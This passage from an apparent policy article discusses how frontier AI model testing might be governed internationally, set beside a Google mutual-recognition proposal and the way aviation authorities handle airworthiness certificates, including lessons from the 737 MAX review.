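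An American self-regulatory body would be hard to turn into an international one. Under Thomas's plan, foreign companies would have to obey the body's rules but could not vote on them, and foreign nationals could not get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests. He sees a longer-term answer in a Google proposal under which each country would test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals.

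ICAO's members already do something similar with certificates of airworthiness, and the 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on another country's approval. A country without a manufacturer can still help check such an approval. The panel that reviewed Boeing's certification records included experts from Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The three companies' leaders do not promise foreign experts that kind of access to a frontier model in any of their proposals.
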